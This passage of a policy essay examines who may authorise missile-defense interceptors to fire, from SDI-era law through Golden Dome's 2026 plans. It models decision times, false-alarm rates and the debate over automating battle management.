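The Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), which President Reagan announced in 1983, raised the problem again, although most of its designs did not use nuclear warheads. The plan for its first phase included one or several thousand interceptors in orbit and about 1,000 on the ground, according to CSIS's *The Evolution of Homeland Missile Defense*. The orbital interceptors were supposed to hit Soviet missiles in the boost phase, while the missiles' engines were still burning.

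At a hearing of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee in April 1984, officials acknowledged that a national missile defense might have to react before anyone could consult the president. Senator Paul Tsongas asked whether anybody had told Reagan that he was out of the decision. George Keyworth, the president's science adviser, said that he himself had not.

The senators' objection concerned the risk of a mistaken attack as well as the president's dignity. A boost-phase weapon fires at a rocket over or near the country that launched it, when the defender has seen only the first part of its flight. If the rocket is carrying a satellite, the defender has attacked a peaceful launch. Supporters could reply that the weapon would destroy rockets instead of cities, and that a president could set the conditions for firing beforehand. That reply is reasonable in a war, but it depends on how well the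 conditions distinguish missiles from other rockets.

Congress responded in December 1987. Section 224 of that year's defense act barred federal agencies from planning, funding or supporting command systems for boost-phase defense that could begin firing "except by affirmative human decision at an appropriate level of authority." The U.S. Code's *Title 10—Armed Forces § 2431* (2001) still printed the provision among its notes.

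Three features of that sentence affect how much it restricts:

- It covers the boost phase and the short period afterward, when a missile releases its warheads. It does not cover the midcourse phase, where a person has far more time. Congress thus required a human decision exactly where one was hardest to fit in, probably because a mistake there could hit somebody else's lawful launch.
- It does not name the president. An "appropriate level" could mean a general or a colonel on duty.
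- It requires a human decision to *initiate* fire. On a strict reading, a person must approve every shot. On a looser one, an officer could approve the start of a battle and let the computer direct the rest, as with Safeguard.

The strict reading would rule out most boost-phase defense against solid-fuel missiles, which, by the earlier calculations, leave no decision time. The looser reading allows it if an officer can act before the first missile launches. If the provision is still law, it affects the interceptors that Golden Dome's managers want to put in orbit.

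### The interceptors in Alaska and California

Today's defense is easier to control. Ground-based Midcourse Defense has 44 interceptors in silos, most of them at Fort Greely in Alaska and the rest at Vandenberg in California. They destroy a target in space by colliding with it and carry no explosive warhead. Army National Guard soldiers operate the system in shifts, with crews of five at Fort Greely and in Colorado.

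The crew does not vote on a launch. Under American doctrine, authority over these interceptors comes from the president, who can delegate it. The natural choice is the four-star officer in charge of Northern Command, which defends the American homeland. Public documents do not make clear when that officer may fire without first reaching the president.

A small expected attack also leaves more time to decide on each missile. CSIS says the system is meant to stop an unspecified number of missiles from North Korea and Iran. An early version from the Clinton years was meant to stop five. An older plan, meant for attacks by smaller powers and accidental launches by a major one, covered 10 to 200 warheads. If the crew has 6 minutes for decisions, the low end of the earlier midcourse estimate, it has 72 seconds for each of five missiles but less than 2 seconds for each of 200 warheads.

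#### Does the president fit?

The table below extends the earlier model of random delays. The illustrative average times are 20 seconds for the commander, who is already watching, and another 5 minutes for the president, counted from the commander's request, because somebody has to find him, brief him and get an answer.

| Who must approve | Within 30 s | Within 6 min | Within 16 min |
|---|---|---|---|
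| Commander alone | 78% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |
| Commander, then president | 5% | 68% | 96% |

The first column is a generous case for boost-phase defense because it assumes the government has bought enough extra interceptors to allow a 30-second pause. Even then, the president almost never answers in time. The other columns cover the range of times for midcourse defense. A commander with delegated authority has ample time to decide, while asking the president is reasonable with 16 minutes but very risky with 6.

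Even when the president has time to decide, waiting for his answer may leave too little time for a second shot. A sensible compromise would be to warn the president at once but let the commander fire if no answer has come by the last safe moment, which would in effect give the president a veto.

#### A second kind of evidence

Midcourse defense also leaves time to check the warning. The Nautilus Institute's *USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16 Missile EW and NC3* describes how U.S. Strategic Command judges a possible launch seen from space using "dual phenomenology", which means confirming an event with two physically different kinds of sensor. These are usually a satellite that detects the engine's heat and a radar that tracks the object.

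A defender may have to fire at a rocket in its boost phase before radar can help. By the horizon formula given earlier, a radar 15 meters above the ground can detect a rocket at an altitude of 20 km only from within about 600 km. If the rocket is launched from deep inside Russia or China, a foreign ground radar will probably not detect it at that altitude. A second infrared satellite would help locate the rocket, but it would be less useful for identifying it because it would detect the same heat as the first.

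### Golden Dome through late 2026

Golden Dome is supposed to go far beyond the present system, but its first stage is limited. According to the Arms Control Association's *Golden Dome to Defend Against Decapitation, Rogue Attacks* (2026), Guetlein said in September that this stage would connect existing weapons and sensors and be complete by 2028. It is meant to stop attacks by "rogue" states and surprise strikes on the country's leaders. The second stage, due by 2035, would rely on newer technology such as lasers.

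The orbital interceptors are further behind than the 2028 date might suggest. Twelve contractors had passed a first round of ground tests by August 2026, but the tests covered design and components, and the requirements varied by company. Prototype flight tests are due to begin in 2027. Larger production contracts would follow only if Guetlein's office judges the idea feasible.

#### What officials have disclosed about command

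Gopalaswamy and Dant report that Guetlein told an Air Force conference on September 14, 2026, that control could be "100% human-in-the-loop" in peacetime and become more automated as the threat accelerated. Aviation Week's *Golden Dome Czar Sees AI Role To Speed Up Decision-Making* (2026) reports that senior military leaders expect artificial intelligence to play a key role in the command system. Neither statement distinguishes a computer that recommends an interceptor from one that launches it.

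In earlier testimony, in April, Guetlein told senators that Golden Dome would "expand decision space" and give the president options, but he didn't discuss who would order an interceptor to fire. He may have meant that stopping the first missiles would give a president longer to decide whether to retaliate. On that view, letting a computer or a commander fire conventional interceptors quickly could help preserve human control over nuclear weapons.

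The practical arrangements are also unfinished. ExecutiveGov reported in October that Northern Command's task force for the program had about 100 people. A planning session at the end of that month was supposed to settle the roles of the three main operations centers, two in Colorado and one in Florida. Those roles include authority over crews, since a crew under attack needs to know which center can order it to stop.

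By November the command system had been through several tests. Marcia Holmes, the program's deputy director, said it had passed "with flying colors" (DefenseScoop, *CR not slowing Golden Dome progress, deputy director argues*, 2026). The program has released few details, so outsiders cannot tell whether people approved shots in the tests or how many false targets there were. Congress was still arguing over how to pay for the program, though Holmes said the money for the 2028 goals was already committed.

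#### When the approvers are the target

In the 2028 stage, where existing interceptors face a few missiles from North Korea, a commander should usually have time to decide. The surprise strike on the country's leaders leaves less time. If a submarine fired a ballistic missile at Washington from 1,500 km away, the missile would arrive in about 9 minutes, by the simple flight-time formula used earlier for rockets. If detection, tracking and the interceptor's flight took 6 of those minutes, 3 would remain for the decision.

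In the model above, the commander almost always answers within 3 minutes, but the commander and then the president both answer within that limit only 41% of the time. If the attack also cuts off contact with the president in a quarter of cases, the figure falls to 31%. Requiring the president's consent would give the enemy a reason to attack him first. Eisenhower's government faced the same problem and responded by naming commanders who could act without the president.

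Delegation solves this without automating the shot. The commander needs to be in a different location, with his own access to the sensor data and clear instructions for what to do if he loses contact with Washington. He could use a conventional interceptor under much looser conditions than the 1950s instructions set for nuclear weapons, because a wrong decision would do less harm.

### Who decides that the threat has accelerated?

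Lisa Porter, a former deputy under secretary of defense for research and engineering, argues that defending the country against hypersonic salvos and massed missile attacks requires command systems that decide without human input, because people would have too little time (Sherman, 2025, *Golden Dome requires fully autonomous battle management, former DOD official says*).

Her argument is strong for the attacks she describes. If 200 missiles are in boost phase at once, no headquarters can match each one with an interceptor by hand. But that doesn't mean software should also decide when a war has started. A person could make that decision once and let the computer assign the interceptors. The same urgency also doesn't apply to a single missile in midcourse.

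Gopalaswamy and Dant support Golden Dome and accept that orbital weapons leave no time for a human decision on each shot. They object that Guetlein described a sliding scale without explaining who would adjust it. They ask who decides that the threat has accelerated, which shots the system may then take, and what happens if a track could be either a launch or debris. They also worry that an adversary could learn what makes the defense more automatic.

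An enemy who knows that a burst of rocket launches switches on automatic fire could stage harmless launches to provoke a mistake. It could also avoid every sign of a crisis before a real attack, so that the defense still needs a person's approval to fire when the first missile is launched.

The second possibility exposes a gap in the peacetime setting. A surprise attack begins in peacetime, and a solid-fuel missile may burn out before anyone has changed that setting. If every orbital shot needs a person's consent at that point, the boost-phase interceptors will probably miss the first salvo. To stop it, they would need permission to fire in advance, which would mean that peacetime control isn't fully human-in-the-loop.

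Gopalaswamy and Dant recommend writing the rules in advance and rehearsing them. They think the government has bought sensors and interceptors but not the rules that connect them. This may be too harsh, since a group of companies is building the program's command software and the program has tested it. They also work in an industry that would be paid to supply what they say is missing. Still, good software does not determine who may activate it, and officials have not said publicly who may.

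#### What current law requires

Under a newer rule in the U.S. Code's *Chapter 551*, only federal officials, federal employees or members of the armed forces may decide to intercept a missile, which includes selecting the target and authorizing the launch. The section's main purpose is to stop the Pentagon from buying interceptions as a subscription from a private company.

A literal reading would also exclude a computer, which is neither an official nor a soldier. But the Pentagon could argue that the officer who switches on automatic fire makes the decision. The section is clear about contractors, but it doesn't mention automation, so its application to software is unclear. It also doesn't require that the president or someone of a particular rank decide.

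The rules for nuclear weapons are more explicit. A 2024 provision printed in the U.S. Code makes it national policy that artificial intelligence should not compromise the principle of requiring "positive human actions" in carrying out the president's decisions on nuclear weapons. The policy does not cover Golden Dome's conventional interceptors, even though firing one at the wrong rocket could start a nuclear crisis.

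### The cost of a mistaken launch

A mistaken launch from Alaska would waste an interceptor that costs tens of millions of dollars and leave one fewer for a real attack. The interceptor would probably hit nothing. The main danger is that another country might misread the launch, particularly Russia, because an interceptor aimed at a North Korean missile could fly toward Russian territory.

The explosion of a nuclear interceptor can also cause harm. Killian's panel thought the effects would be minor for weapons used against bombers, and in 1957 five Air Force officers stood under a test burst at 18,000 feet to show the public it was safe. A mistaken shot in peacetime would still kill anyone aboard the aircraft. Safeguard's Spartan was a far larger weapon, and a burst of that size in space could damage satellites and electrical equipment over a wide area.

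Stein and colleagues warn that a very fast defense might fire at a space launch. A space-based shot at a peaceful rocket could kill a crew or destroy an expensive satellite. It would also be an attack on another state, perhaps above its own territory. These consequences are a more serious objection than the loss of the interceptor.

The earlier comparison of harms shows how much depends on the other country's response. In this table, the harm from one nuclear warhead hitting a city counts as 1. The other values are invented, and the table assumes the shot would work against a real missile.

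| Mistaken shot | Harm | Fire if the chance of a real attack is above |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional interceptor hits nothing | 0.0001 | 0.01% |
| Orbital interceptor destroys a peaceful rocket, with no retaliation | 0.001 | 0.1% |
| Nuclear interceptor explodes, with no retaliation | 0.05 | 5% |
| Orbital interceptor destroys a peaceful rocket, with a 1% chance of a war in which 500 warheads hit cities | 5 | 83% |

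A small risk of war outweighs everything else in the table. A second layer of defense raises the threshold further. If the midcourse interceptors would stop half of the missiles that the orbital ones let through, holding fire does half as much expected harm, and the threshold in the last row rises from 83% to 91%.

Whether a launch reaches that threshold depends on the situation as well as the sensors. Suppose other countries launch 150 space rockets a year and a single missile attack comes once a century. Suppose the software recognizes every attack but mistakes one peaceful rocket in 1,000 for a missile. The software would raise about 15 false alarms for each real attack, so only about 6% of its alarms would be real. If it fired automatically, it would hit a peaceful rocket about once every seven years.

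In a severe crisis, an alarm from the same software could be much more likely to be real. If one launch in ten were an attack, the chance would be about 99%. This is the best argument for Guetlein's sliding scale, because evidence that would not justify a shot in peacetime would justify one in a crisis.

It also makes who moves the scale more important than who approves each shot. A president has time to move it if a crisis builds over hours or days, and could limit the change to certain launch areas and set it to expire. In peacetime, the same figures support holding the orbital interceptors back and leaving a lone missile to the midcourse layer, where a commander has minutes to find out what it is.
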